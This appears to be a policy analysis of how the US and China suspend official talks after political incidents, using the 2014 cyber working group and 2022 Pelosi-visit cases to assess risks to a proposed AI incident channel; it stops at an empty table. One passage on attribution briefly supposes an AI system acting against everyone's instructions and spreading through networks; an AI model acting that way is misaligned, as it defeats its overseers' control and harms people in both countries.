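# Suspending US–China talks after political incidents, and the risk to AI safety channels

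## Which official talks the two governments hold, and what suspending them means

The US and Chinese governments talk through standing arrangements, or channels, that range from meetings between the two presidents to a telephone line between defence officials. Both governments have at times stopped using some of these channels after an incident that angered them. In September 2026 they agreed to add a channel for AI-related incidents and an AI Dialogue (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Washington calls the latter the Super Intelligence Dialogue (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The incident channel is meant to let either side alert the other directly to a serious event (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

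If an AI system from one country did serious damage in the other, and the two governments fell out over who caused it, the channel meant for such an incident might be closed just when it was needed. The incident itself may make one government want to close it. A government may also close it for reasons unrelated to AI, because both governments practise issue linkage, which means making cooperation on one subject depend on the other side's conduct on another.

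### The channels, from presidents to retired admirals

Leaders' meetings settle issues that lower officials cannot, and give those officials their instructions. Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed to map out an action plan for what Beijing calls a "constructive" relationship "of strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

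Between summits, ministers negotiate on particular subjects. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (May 2025) named Vice Premier He Lifeng as China's representative for the trade talks, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer as the American representatives.

Working groups are well below that level and deal with practical arrangements. One of them, the two militaries' Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group, met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. The counterparts were a principal director from the Pentagon's policy office and a Chinese senior colonel, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026).

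The broader military talks cover policy and safety. In the Defense Policy Coordination Talks (DPCT), policy officials from the two defence ministries explain their intentions and air their disputes. The U.S. Department of War's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2025) describes the nineteenth round, between a deputy assistant secretary and a Chinese major general. An older arrangement, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) of January 1998, covers safety at sea and in the air. Kan's history for the Congressional Research Service, *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (2013), notes that the agreement only arranged meetings and made no provision for communication during a crisis.

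Washington formally proposed a telephone line between the two defence establishments in February 2004, and the two sides signed an agreement on the Defense Telephone Link four years later. They first used it operationally in May 2008, to discuss American relief flights after the Sichuan earthquake. Kan notes that Defense Secretary Robert Gates did not use it when Chinese ships harassed American surveillance ships in March 2009.

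All of these are Track 1 talks, which are held between officials. In Track 2 talks, private experts meet and may brief officials afterwards. They can try out an idea without committing a government to it. The Sanya Initiative, which began in February 2008, brought retired American generals and admirals together with Chinese counterparts. The group was only loosely private. Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, met it in 2009, and the Chinese participants asked the Americans to help with Beijing's objections to particular US laws. Although the group was unofficial, the 2010 dispute over arms sales to Taiwan still disrupted one of its meetings. It did meet that October.

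The two governments have approached these levels of talks differently. David Finkelstein and John Unangst, of the American research organisation CNA, argued in 1999 that Washington worked from the bottom up, hoping low-level contact would lead to understanding and then to strategic agreement, while Beijing wanted the strategic agreement first and specific activities afterwards. In a passage that Kan quotes, they wrote that the leaders of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, regarded the military relationship as "a political undertaking for strategic reasons".

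That study is old, but the contrast it drew still shows in how the two sides described the working group of November 2026. The Pentagon's text was about "practical communication measures to reduce risks". In Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S.* (2026), the Chinese spokesperson's account of the agenda began with how to deliver on the two presidents' consensus. If Beijing does think this way, it will probably treat a working-level AI channel as a product of good relations, while Washington will want to keep it going precisely when relations are bad.

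### Cancelled, postponed, suspended, unanswered

Press reports use "suspend", "cancel", "freeze" and "break off" more or less interchangeably. The acts behind the words differ a good deal.

A cancellation drops one meeting. To protest arms sales to Taiwan, China refused to hold the annual MMCA meeting due in October 2007; the next one took place in February 2008. A postponement promises a later date or leaves room for one. After another arms sale, China put off meetings that Deputy Secretary of State James Steinberg was due to hold in Beijing in February 2010, and he held them in early March. A suspension is a declared halt with no date for resuming. The United States suspended military contacts after the Tiananmen crackdown of June 1989 and did not re-engage with the PLA until the autumn of 1993.

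Contact can also fail because one side doesn't answer the phone. Joseph Prueher, an American admiral, told a Chinese naval officer in 1997 that during the 1996 Taiwan Strait crisis he had been "wishing I had your telephone number". He was ambassador in Beijing in April 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane over the South China Sea. In the immediate aftermath, neither the Chinese foreign ministry nor the PLA answered or returned his calls. Such silence may be a refusal, or it may mean that no one yet has permission to speak, and it is hard for the caller to tell which.

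These differences matter when comparing episodes, because a government's announcements are a poor guide to what it does. On 30 January 2010 Beijing announced that it would postpone "partial" military exchanges. Some three weeks later Admiral Michael Mullen, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said he knew of no activity under way that China had called off, and that same month China let an American aircraft carrier visit Hong Kong. China has also refused many meetings without announcing a suspension. In May 2023 SpaceWar reported a senior US defence official's count that since 2021 China had declined or ignored more than a dozen requests for meetings between senior leaders and nearly ten at working level. The Pentagon's annual report, quoted in the Washington Times (2023), said that in 2022 the PLA "largely denied, canceled and ignored" regular engagements. Both accounts come from the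 US government, which had an interest in a long list.

Labels also mislead in smaller ways. The headline *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024) refers to one refused meeting, not a declared halt. Beijing's "canceled" DPCT round of 2022 sounds like the loss of one meeting, but it was in effect a suspension, because the talks did not resume until January 2024. Breaking Defense describes the cancellation as part of a wide-ranging freeze on military communications. The Arms Control Association's *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications* reports that the two countries' top officers held a video call about two weeks before the talks resumed.

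For an AI incident channel, the most worrying form of suspension is the unanswered call. A dialogue can resume after a six-month break with some loss, but a warning line is most useful in the first hours or days of an emergency, so a week of unanswered calls would be a complete failure, even though it would be too short to appear in any list of suspensions.

### Why a government stops talking

One motive for suspending talks is to punish the other government for something it has already done, with or without a demand attached. This only hurts a government that wants the talks. Kan describes a debate in Washington over whether American officials had given the PLA leverage by valuing military contacts so highly. In January 2011 a Pentagon official, Michael Schiffer, said that neither side should treat the contacts as a reward or as "punishment or a penalty". China's halts fell particularly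 on the US Navy, the service arguing for engagement with China. Punishing a supporter of engagement may have been clumsy, or it may have been shrewd, since the navy had the most to lose.

A government can also use talks to press for a future concession, by naming what it wants and making the talks conditional on getting it. In September 2026 Beijing told Washington that it intended to cancel that month's summit if the United States approved new arms sales to Taiwan beforehand, according to The Straits Times' *China threatens to cancel summit if US approves new arms sales* (2026). The summit went ahead, and at the end of the month a $14 billion arms package was still on hold, according to ABC News' *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged* (2026). This is consistent with the threat having worked, though the hold may have had other causes.

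A government may also halt talks to show anger to its own public. The other side's reaction then matters less, and the government would probably choose a visible step that gives up fairly little. Donald Rumsfeld's conduct in 2001 looks a little like this. After the collision, the Pentagon drafted a memorandum outlining a suspension of contacts with the PLA, and the White House objected. Rumsfeld then told reporters that he had ruled out visits by ships and aircraft, and social contacts, because "it really wasn't business as usual". A wish to punish China would also explain what he did, and most halts probably have more than one motive.

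Even so, the motive affects which channel is at risk. A government that wants to punish the other side or bargain with it will suspend whatever talks the other side values, so an incident channel that Washington openly wants is a natural target. If it wants to be seen to be angry, it needs to suspend something the public has heard of, and a summit or a named dialogue serves that purpose far better than a line between duty officers.

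### Taiwan as the usual trigger

Taiwan causes more suspensions than any other subject, partly for legal reasons. Beijing regards the island as its own territory. Washington's defence treaty with Taiwan lapsed at the end of 1979, but the Taiwan Relations Act makes it US policy to provide the island with defensive arms, without committing the United States to fight for it. Arms sales therefore recur, and each major one comes with a dated notice to Congress to which Beijing can respond. According to Kan, the PLA cut back contacts after such notices in 2007, 2008, 2010 and 2011. Political visits have a similar effect. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *China Shows ‘Concerning Lack of Interest’ in Talks, DOD Says* links China's unwillingness to talk in April 2023 to arms sales and to meetings between members of Congress and Taiwanese leaders. Neither government can easily remove the cause, because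 Washington would have to abandon a settled policy or Beijing a claim to sovereignty. The dispute has also persisted as relations have improved. Robson (2026) reports that at an embassy reception in July 2026, a Pentagon official spoke of repairing a "once broken" military channel, and the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, welcomed the improvement and then listed Taiwan among four "red lines".

### Reading one episode against another

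Episodes can be compared by what triggered them, which government halted talks, which channel it halted, how long the halt lasted, and how it ended. Kan's record includes all five facts for one halt by the United States and one by China. Both halts ended with the Defense Consultative Talks, a meeting of senior defence officials that dates from 1997.

| | The American limits of 2001 | The Chinese halt of 2011 |
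|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The EP-3 collision on 1 April, after which China detained the crew for 11 days | Notice to Congress of major arms sales to Taiwan on 21 September |
| Who halted | Defense Secretary Rumsfeld | The PLA |
| Which channel | Ship and aircraft visits and social contacts; all other military contacts needed case-by-case approval | Visits by the US Pacific commander and an army band, an anti-piracy drill and a medical exercise |
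| How long | About a year and a half | Under three months |
| How it ended | Rumsfeld resumed the Defense Consultative Talks in late 2002, after Jiang Zemin's visit to Texas | The PLA hosted the Defense Consultative Talks in Beijing in December |

The trigger is the event that a government gives as its reason, but the real reason may be different. The PLA declined to host Gates in June 2010 and cited arms sales. But South Korea had just found that North Korea, which Beijing supported, had sunk a South Korean warship, and Kan suggests that this may have made the timing of a visit awkward. In 2002, the PLA stopped sending officers to an American military college in Honolulu, ostensibly because Taiwanese students had begun to attend. By 2010, the US military had concluded that this was a convenient excuse.

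The length of a halt depends on which event is counted as its end. The halt after the January 2010 arms sales lasted just over a month if it ended with Deputy Secretary of State Steinberg's visit to Beijing in March, eight months if it ended when the PLA asked to resume all exchanges in September, and nearly a year if it ended with Defense Secretary Gates's visit in January 2011.

Case studies can show the order of events and the reasons officials gave, and counts can show what share of incidents of a given kind stopped talks. Theory can explain why a government would break off talks it also needs, and survey experiments can test whether its public rewards it for doing so. Comparisons with other rival states can show whether some channels stay open through crises that close others.

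## Case evidence from 2014: the cyber working group after the indictment of Chinese officers

The US–China Cyber Working Group met twice in the thirteen months between its announcement and its suspension. John Kerry, then secretary of state, announced it in Beijing on 13 April 2013 without giving details, according to the BBC's *US and China to set up cyber security working group*. The two governments had been accusing each other of hacking. That February, the American security firm Mandiant had blamed PLA Unit 61398 for attacks on 115 companies in the United States. In March, Thomas Donilon, President Obama's national security adviser, publicly called on China to investigate and stop such thefts. The Diplomat (2015) presents China's agreement to the group as a response to this pressure, but dates the agreement to June, two months after Kerry's announcement.

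### Two meetings and a leak

Christopher Painter of the State Department and Dai Bing of the Chinese foreign ministry led the working group's first meeting, in Washington on 8 July 2013. Military and civilian officials attended. The agenda covered norms of state behaviour, espionage and the theft of intellectual property, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., China Meet on Cybersecurity* (2013). American officials wanted China to stop stealing from companies. They also feared that a cyber incident could lead to armed conflict, because neither side knew what the other would treat as an attack. Segal's testimony to a congressional commission, *U.S. Responses to the China Cyber Challenge* (2022), describes this fear as long-standing in Washington.

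The American position had weakened by the time the working group met. In June 2013, two days before Obama met Xi Jinping in California, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had taken from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying service. BBC's *US-China cyber security working group meets* recounts Snowden's claim to a Hong Kong newspaper that the NSA had run more than 61,000 hacking operations worldwide, many of them against targets in Hong Kong and mainland China. Washington had wanted to use the group to confront China about its conduct, but the Chinese side could now reply, as a senior American defence official summarised it in The Washington Post's *Indictment of PLA hackers is part of broad U.S. strategy*, that "the United States is actually the king of all hacking".

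China kept attending anyway. Segal writes in *Chinese Predictions for Cyberspace in 2014* that the group met again in the first week of December 2013, with no public account of any progress. The Post reports that Painter and a Pentagon official, Eric Rosenbach, went to Beijing that month, probably for the same talks, and explained American doctrine on cyber operations in the hope that the Chinese would explain theirs. The Chinese did not, but the two sides scheduled another session for July 2014.

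### 19 May 2014

On 19 May the US Justice Department unsealed charges against five officers of Unit 61398: Wang Dong, Sun Kailiang, Wen Xinyu, Huang Zhenyu and Gu Chunhui. The 31 counts covered 2006 to 2014 and included computer fraud, economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* names six victims: Westinghouse, the American subsidiaries of SolarWorld, U.S. Steel, Allegheny Technologies, Alcoa and the United Steelworkers union. Prosecutors alleged, for instance, that Sun stole designs for the pipework of a nuclear plant in 2010, while Westinghouse was building four such plants in China and negotiating terms with a Chinese state company. The attorney general described the charges as the first ever of their kind against another state's hackers.

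According to the Post, senior officials approved the charges because talks had brought little progress. In 2012 Painter had privately shown Chinese officials detailed case studies of three hacked companies, and they had denied everything. The administration then decided to raise the matter at every high-level meeting, while the Justice Department trained its lawyers to build cases. The diplomats knew what the department was doing, although, as The Diplomat stresses, it was not normally a significant player in American diplomacy. A senior official told the Post that Beijing's reaction "was not unanticipated".

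China responded barely an hour after the indictment was announced, The Hindu reported. Qin Gang, spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, called the charges a fabrication, accused the United States of large-scale hacking, and urged Washington to "immediately correct its mistake and withdraw the 'indictment'". He then announced that China was suspending the working group's activities, citing "the lack of sincerity on the part of the US" in solving cyber problems through dialogue. His statement, published by the ministry as *China Reacts Strongly to US Announcement of Indictment Against Chinese Personnel* (2014), ends with a warning that China would react further as the situation evolved.

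Qin's stated reason for the suspension was that Washington had gone to court over a matter it had agreed to discuss. He demanded that the charges be withdrawn, but he did not explicitly say that the group would resume if Washington complied, or that it would stay suspended otherwise. That left Beijing free to return on other terms. The quick reply also suggests that Beijing did not need long to decide what to give up, though officials may have prepared the response in advance.

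### The damage stayed within cyber

China suspended the cyber working group after the indictment, but few other exchanges were affected. Because the accused were serving military officers, Beijing could have halted military exchanges instead, a possibility that Robert Daly, an American China specialist, raised in a ChinaFile discussion that week. China's top general had just visited Washington, and the Chinese navy was due to join an American-led exercise that summer. The annual Strategic and Economic Dialogue, a meeting of senior ministers, still went ahead in Beijing in July. In November the two militaries signed two memoranda on confidence-building measures, and the presidents issued a joint announcement on climate change. The one possible spillover was commercial. Segal, in *The Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2014*, saw growing pressure on American technology companies in China,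 but attributed it partly to the Snowden disclosures.

China followed a similar rule when it suspended military contacts over US arms sales to Taiwan. Suspending only the talks related to a dispute keeps the dispute from spreading. It also means that an accusation is most likely to halt the talks set up to deal with its subject.

A less principled explanation is that Beijing gave up the group readily because it was worth little to China by then. Segal's testimony supports this. He told the commission that cyber talks were "clearly something Washington wanted more than Beijing", and that China often used them as a bargaining point, offering or withdrawing them as relations changed. Graham Webster, another contributor to the ChinaFile discussion, thought the United States might lose little too, because the group had probably made little progress and could hardly have made much by meeting every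 few months.

China-US Focus, however, points out that China's commitment to the talks had survived Snowden's disclosures, and that the indictment alone halted them. This shows that Beijing was willing to attend, but not that it would have given up much to keep attending, since after the disclosures the meetings gave Chinese officials a chance to press their own complaints. What those officials did four months after the suspension is better evidence that they wanted something from the talks.

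### How the talks came back

The United States soon sought to resume the working group. *U.S. seeks resumption of cyber talks with China* (Pennington, 2014) reports that in late June 2014 Daniel Russel, the senior American diplomat for East Asia, called the discussions "useful and important" and said that the United States was ready to resume them. Kerry raised the matter in Beijing on 10 July. State Councillor Yang Jiechi replied that he hoped the American side would "create conditions" for dialogue, which could have meant anything from dropping the charges to changing its tone. FCW's *No thawing of cyber tensions on Kerry’s Beijing trip* (2014) also records that a journalist asked Kerry about a new report that Chinese hackers had broken into the US government's personnel office. Kerry had only just heard of the report and had not raised it, and the working group meant to discuss such incidents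 was still suspended.

In September, Chinese officials came to Washington and discussed cyber issues privately. A State Department official confirmed the talks to The Washington Times (2014) and said that the two governments used "a variety of channels" to discuss these issues. Diplomats and National Security Council staff took part on the American side, but nobody from the Pentagon's cyber staff did. The subjects included the indictment itself, so Beijing was willing to discuss the dispute that had led it to suspend the group, as long as it did not have to revive the group. Beijing had publicly demanded that Washington withdraw the charges, and it may have feared the domestic political damage from backing down, which political scientists call audience costs.

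Formal talks took another year and came only after the United States threatened sanctions. On 30 August 2015 the Washington Post reported that the Obama administration was preparing sanctions over cyber theft (cited in National Bureau of Asian Research, 2015). According to Segal's testimony, the likely targets were Chinese state-owned enterprises and senior officials. Xi was due in Washington within weeks for a state visit, and on 16 September Obama called the thefts "an act of aggression that has to stop" (Congressional Research Service, *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*). China sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's highest-ranking officials, to negotiate.

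On 25 September, the two presidents announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" cyber theft of intellectual property to give its companies a competitive advantage. Each would respond in good time to the other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity. The two governments also agreed to hold a ministerial dialogue twice a year, set up a hotline, and create a group of senior experts to discuss norms. The White House's *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015) and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) give these terms in almost the same words, which is unusual for the two governments.

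| Date | Event | Full months since the suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-September 2014 | Quiet cyber talks in Washington | About 4 |
| 25 September 2015 | Obama and Xi announce the cyber agreement | 16 |
| 1 December 2015 | First ministerial dialogue on cybercrime | 18 |
| 7 December 2016 | Third ministerial dialogue, with the hotline launched | 30 |
| 4 October 2017 | First meeting of the successor dialogue | 40 |

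The gap was therefore sixteen months if measured to an agreement and eighteen if measured to a formal meeting. The Diplomat's *China US Talks on Cybercrime* (2016) uses the second measure, reporting no official cyber discussions between May 2014 and December 2015, apart from quiet contact.

Justice and homeland security officials led the dialogue that replaced the working group for the United States, and the minister of public security led it for China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015) lists a dozen or so participating agencies, which include neither the Pentagon nor the PLA. The dialogue dealt with police work, such as guidelines for requesting assistance and a joint exercise on made-up cases. Norms of state behaviour went to the senior experts group, which according to Segal met only once, in May 2016.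 The part of the old agenda that fared worst was therefore how a cyber incident might lead to war, which was arguably the most important part.

The hotline was slow to launch. In December 2015 the ministers promised to define its scope and procedures. The following June they planned to test it before September, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Second U.S.-China Cybercrime and Related Issues High Level Joint Dialogue* (2016). In December 2016, more than fourteen months after the presidents had agreed to the hotline, the ministers welcomed its launch, according to the department's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016). Lynch and Johnson, in *Joint Statement by Attorney General Loretta E. Lynch*, described it as a way to deal with urgent issues or difficulties that officials had failed to resolve by other means, so it was not at first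 designed as a warning line.

Under President Trump, the arrangement became the Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue, which also covered deportations, narcotics and fugitives. In October 2017, both sides affirmed the 2015 commitments and agreed to keep the hotline, now for urgent issues connected with "significant cybersecurity incidents". A further round in 2018 would depend on progress, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue* (2017).

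### Did the indictment cost a channel or win an agreement?

Critics of the indictment could point to what the suspension interrupted. In July 2013 James Lewis, a former American official, had told a House subcommittee that China still denied cyber theft in public but that "[i]n private, they aren't disavowing it anymore". If he was right, private talks were making progress that public charges could not. At the end of 2014 Segal judged the suspension "bad for both sides", because the two countries shared an interest in preventing third-party attacks on critical infrastructure and needed a dedicated channel to make progress on it. Rogier Creemers, a scholar of Chinese internet policy, argued in the ChinaFile discussion that the victims should have sued the Chinese companies that used the stolen information. A civil judgment could have cost those companies money abroad, and the government could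 have kept its working group. He conceded that the evidence would be very difficult to handle and that the first company to sue would risk its access to the Chinese market.

The indictment can also be read in the opposite way, as the first step in a campaign that worked. John Carlin, who ran the Justice Department's national security division, said in the week of the charges that they could justify economic sanctions, and fifteen months later a threat of sanctions brought Meng to Washington. *Getting to Yes with China in Cyberspace* (Harold, Libicki and Cevallos, 2016), a study for the RAND Corporation, similarly concludes that Washington may need to increase the penalties for theft to bring China into negotiations and keep it there.

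The timing suggests that the sanctions threat, rather than the indictment, led to the agreement. Beijing made no public concessions for more than a year after the charges, then reached an agreement within four weeks of the sanctions report. The threat had force because Xi did not want his state visit spoiled. The indictment may have made the threat more believable by showing that Washington could name culprits and would put up with a quarrel, but its role was secondary.

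The agreement's effect is also uncertain. The security firm FireEye counted about sixty network compromises in February 2013 by the China-based groups it tracked, and fewer than ten in May 2016. But the decline seems to have begun before the agreement. Segal suggests that Beijing was already moving espionage from the PLA to more skilled operators in the Ministry of State Security. On that view, China promised what it already planned to do, and mainly wanted to stop getting caught. By 2018 the commercial hacking was clearly back. On balance, the indictment probably led to the loss of a channel of modest value and contributed modestly to an agreement that held for perhaps two years.

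### How far an AI incident would resemble it

Of the three episodes, this one most resembles an AI incident because the dispute was about who had done something inside a computer network. The United States had technical evidence, China denied the accusation and called the United States a worse offender, and no one both sides trusted could settle the matter. China and Russia had the same difficulty in mind at the United Nations in 2015, when a group of government experts agreed that accusations against states "should be substantiated" and that tracing an attack to a country's territory might not be enough to blame its government. Harold and colleagues add that an agreement on cyber theft would need a method for establishing violations, one that even the guilty party would accept.

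Attribution could be even harder with AI. Investigators might trace the damage to a model that a Chinese company built and still not know whether the government, the company, a customer or a thief had directed it, or whether the system had acted against everyone's instructions. A prosecutor or security agency might publicly make an accusation before diplomats had used the channel. The accusation could come from either country. The United States has charged many more Chinese hackers since 2014, and in April 2025 police in Harbin accused three American agents of cyberattacks. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs backed the charge in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on China Issuing Warrants for U.S. Agents* (2025).

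The 2014 case differs from an AI incident in urgency and intent. The thefts of 2006 to 2014 were past or slow-moving and did China no harm, so Beijing lost little by declining to discuss them. If an AI system were still spreading through networks in both countries, each government would need to know what the other knew, and closing the channel would hurt the side that closed it. The indictment also accused uniformed officers of deliberate theft, and Beijing could hardly engage with it without conceding something about its own military. An accident at a private laboratory would leave a government much more room to share information without admitting anything.

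Finally, the working group was a dialogue with months between sessions, and no cyber hotline existed in May 2014, so the case cannot show whether Beijing would have left one unanswered. It is fair evidence of how an accusation would affect the AI Dialogue, but much weaker evidence for the incident channel. It does suggest that an incident channel could be slow to set up, since the cyber hotline took more than a year even with both presidents' support.

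## Case evidence from 2022: eight measures after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan

In August 2022 China announced that it was halting eight forms of contact with the United States at once, because Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. Only the three military items had much connection with the island, whereas the one working group China halted in 2014 dealt with the subject of the dispute itself. The eight also included climate talks, which American officials had hoped to keep apart from other disputes because both countries needed them. Supporters of an AI safety channel rely on much the same hope.

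### From the warnings to the list

Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Wang Wenbin said Beijing had objected to the trip for four months beforehand (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on August 8, 2022*, 2022). The most senior warning came on 28 July, when Xi Jinping and Joe Biden spoke by telephone for more than two hours. Beijing's account of the call, quoted by Associated Press (2022), included the line "Those who play with fire will perish by it." Associated Press' *White House decries China's rhetoric over Nancy Pelosi's Taiwan visit* (2022) reported on 1 August that the White House had replied it would not "take the bait or engage in saber rattling". Biden had no power to forbid the trip because Pelosi led a separate branch of government.

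Pelosi landed in Taipei on 2 August. China responded first with live-fire military exercises, which began on 4 August in six zones around the island. Its forces also fired an estimated 11 ballistic missiles, according to John Kirby of the National Security Council in the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre and NSC Coordinator* (2022). The White House summoned the Chinese ambassador, Qin Gang, who as a spokesperson in 2014 had announced the suspension of the cyber working group. China's foreign ministry published its list of countermeasures on 5 August.

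Beijing had months to decide what it would cut if Pelosi went, and it took three days after her arrival to announce its list. The list is therefore better evidence of its priorities than the hurried statement of 2014.

### Three cancellations and five suspensions

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed eight measures in *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). The first three cancel military contacts: a talk between theatre commanders (the senior officers who run each side's forces in a region), the Defense Policy Coordination Talks (DPCT) and the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) meetings. The other five suspend cooperation on returning illegal immigrants, legal assistance in criminal matters, transnational crime and counternarcotics, as well as talks on climate change.

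Observers at the time saw a significant difference between "cancelling" and "suspending". The Diplomat took "suspending" to imply that the halt could be temporary, while an unnamed source told China Daily (2022) that the cancelled military talks might never resume. The Chinese original supports a milder reading of "cancelling". China Aerospace Studies Institute's *PRC actions in response to Speaker Pelosi's visit to Taiwan* (2022) prints it beside an English translation. The first line cancels the *arranging* of a telephone call between theatre commanders. Chinese nouns do not normally mark the plural, so the next two lines could each refer to a single upcoming meeting. All three cancelled channels later resumed, one of them before the suspended counternarcotics work.

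### What Beijing cut and what it kept

The Diplomat argued that Beijing had cut the talks that mattered most to the Biden administration and spared those on trade and the economy, arguably its own top priority. The details mostly support this. Washington wanted Chinese help against fentanyl, a synthetic opioid often made from Chinese ingredients, though it complained that Beijing was slow to keep its promises. It also wanted to discuss Americans whom China had barred from leaving the country, three of whom had recently come home with the help of working-level contacts. And it wanted what Biden's officials called "guardrails", arrangements to keep a military incident from growing into a war.

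Beijing had already rejected that last idea in July. A spokesperson said the guardrails already existed in the three joint communiqués underlying diplomatic relations, which are best known for their statements on Taiwan. On this view, preventing a crisis depends on American restraint over Taiwan, not on meetings between officers. A government with this view will see little contradiction in cancelling safety talks during a crisis over Taiwan, and it could easily apply the same reasoning to an AI incident channel.

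The military talks were already infrequent before Beijing cancelled them. The two defence ministries had last held the DPCT in September 2021 and had not met in person for it since January 2020, according to the US Department of Defense's *Pentagon Officials Host Chinese Counterparts for High-Level Talks* (2024). The last MMCA meeting was a virtual one in December 2021. The theatre commanders' channel may hardly have existed. When the presidents later agreed to restore military contacts, the Chinese text referred to *resuming* the DPCT and the MMCA but only to *conducting* calls between theatre commanders. On the military side, then, Beijing took a conspicuous step but gave up fairly little, since it lost only the next round of two infrequent meetings and a call that it had perhaps not yet arranged.

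China left several more important channels off the list. The embassies kept working, and Wang said that China would keep lodging protests through diplomatic channels. Planning for a meeting between the presidents also continued. Kurt Campbell, Biden's coordinator for the region, confirmed a week later that the two leaders had discussed a meeting in their July call and had told their staffs to work out the details (White House, *On-the-Record Press Call by Kurt Campbell*, 2022). China Daily listed the Defense Consultative Talks and the direct telephone line between the defence ministries among the military mechanisms that Beijing had not cancelled. Kirby told reporters on 5 August that senior officers could still talk if they needed to, "even at the tactical level" (Defense One, *In ‘Irresponsible Act,’ China Trims Defense Communications with US*, 2022).

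Beijing left the telephone line officially intact but seems not to have answered it during the week when a missile could have hit the wrong ship. The same day, Politico reported that top Chinese military officials had not returned their American counterparts' calls that week, an account that South China Morning Post's *China ‘justified’ in cancelling defence talks with US* repeats. Politico's three sources were anonymous, but the report fits the unanswered calls of 2001. When a Bloomberg reporter asked Wang on 8 August which lines of communication would stay open, he named none and said that dialogue needed "sincerity in the first place".

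Cutting talks and cooperation that Washington valued looks like punishment, but the Communist Party also had domestic concerns. It was preparing for a congress that autumn at which Xi expected a third term, and it had been stoking nationalism as the economy stumbled, according to the Associated Press' *China halts climate and military dialogue with US over Pelosi’s Taiwan visit* (2022). Publishing the full list of eight measures suited a domestic audience better than quietly refusing to schedule meetings.

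### The climate talks

When China broke off military contacts in 2010 over an arms sale to Taiwan, Defense Secretary Robert Gates complained that Beijing had held progress on shared security problems "hostage" only in the military field. In 2022 China went beyond the military field and suspended climate talks with the United States less than a hundred days before COP27, that year's United Nations climate conference in Egypt. The two countries together produced nearly 40 per cent of the world's fossil-fuel emissions.

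Suspending talks on a shared interest appeals to a government that wants to apply pressure, because the other side cares about the subject and the government that walks out can say it is still doing its own share. Wang made both parts of this argument in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin’s Regular Press Conference on August 10, 2022* (2022), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. He said that the one-China principle, Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China, was the political foundation of the whole relationship, so damage to it would disrupt cooperation of every kind. He also said that China would keep to its targets of peaking carbon dioxide emissions before 2030 and reaching carbon neutrality before 2060, and would go on negotiating with everyone else at the United Nations. Wang complained too that the US Supreme Court had just limited the government's power to regulate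 greenhouse gases and that Washington was sanctioning Chinese solar companies, grievances that would have made the climate talks easier to give up.

John Kerry, Biden's climate envoy, rejected linking climate talks to the dispute over Taiwan. "No country should withhold progress on existential transnational issues because of bilateral differences," he said in a statement quoted in Reuters's *U.S.-China diplomatic breakdown clouds outlook for global climate progress*. His counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, responded through state media that the United States was "fully responsible", according to Caixin's *China’s Climate Envoy Blames U.S. for Beijing’s Decision to Halt Climate Talks* (2022). By the end of August, Kerry was praising China's climate record and saying he hoped the two countries could "get back together" before COP27. In a statement to Reuters, carried in The Business Standard's *US must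 dispel Pelosi's 'negative influence' before climate talks*, China's foreign ministry replied that Washington must first "dispel the negative influence" of Pelosi's visit, but did not say what that would require.

Despite these exchanges, the two sides did not break off all contact. Kerry and Xie had been on cordial terms since the Paris climate agreement negotiations in 2015, and at COP27 in November Xie said that unofficial exchanges with the Americans had continued throughout (S&P Global, 2022). These exchanges maintained the relationship but did not replace negotiation. S&P Global also reported that the American delegation had yet to discuss with China a main subject of the conference, funding for poorer countries already harmed by climate change.

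Biden and Xi met in Bali on 14 November, during the second week of the conference, and the formal climate talks resumed around that time. Washington had taken no public step to meet Beijing's condition. The condition's vague wording may have helped, because it let Beijing decide when the influence had gone.

The resumed climate talks had little substance at first. *Assessing Special Envoy Kerry's Visit to China*, from the American research institute CSIS, identifies no climate progress between the suspension and Kerry's visit to Beijing in July 2023. Bland's *Decentering the U.S.-China Relationship in the Climate Agenda* dates the end of the freeze to that visit rather than to the Bali meeting. The two governments had first announced a joint working group on climate action in Glasgow in 2021, but it was still not fully running in November 2023, when the presidents welcomed discussions about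 "operationalizing" it.

An AI channel would start with fewer advantages than the climate channel had. Kerry and Xie had worked together for years, and an annual conference brought them together whether or not their governments were talking. Officials in a new AI Dialogue will have neither advantage for some time.

### How long each halt lasted

The table shows the number of days to the first resumed meeting, counted from 5 August 2022 and from 15 November 2023, when Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco.

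| Channel | First resumed meeting | Days from 5 August 2022 | Days from Woodside |
|---|---|---|---|
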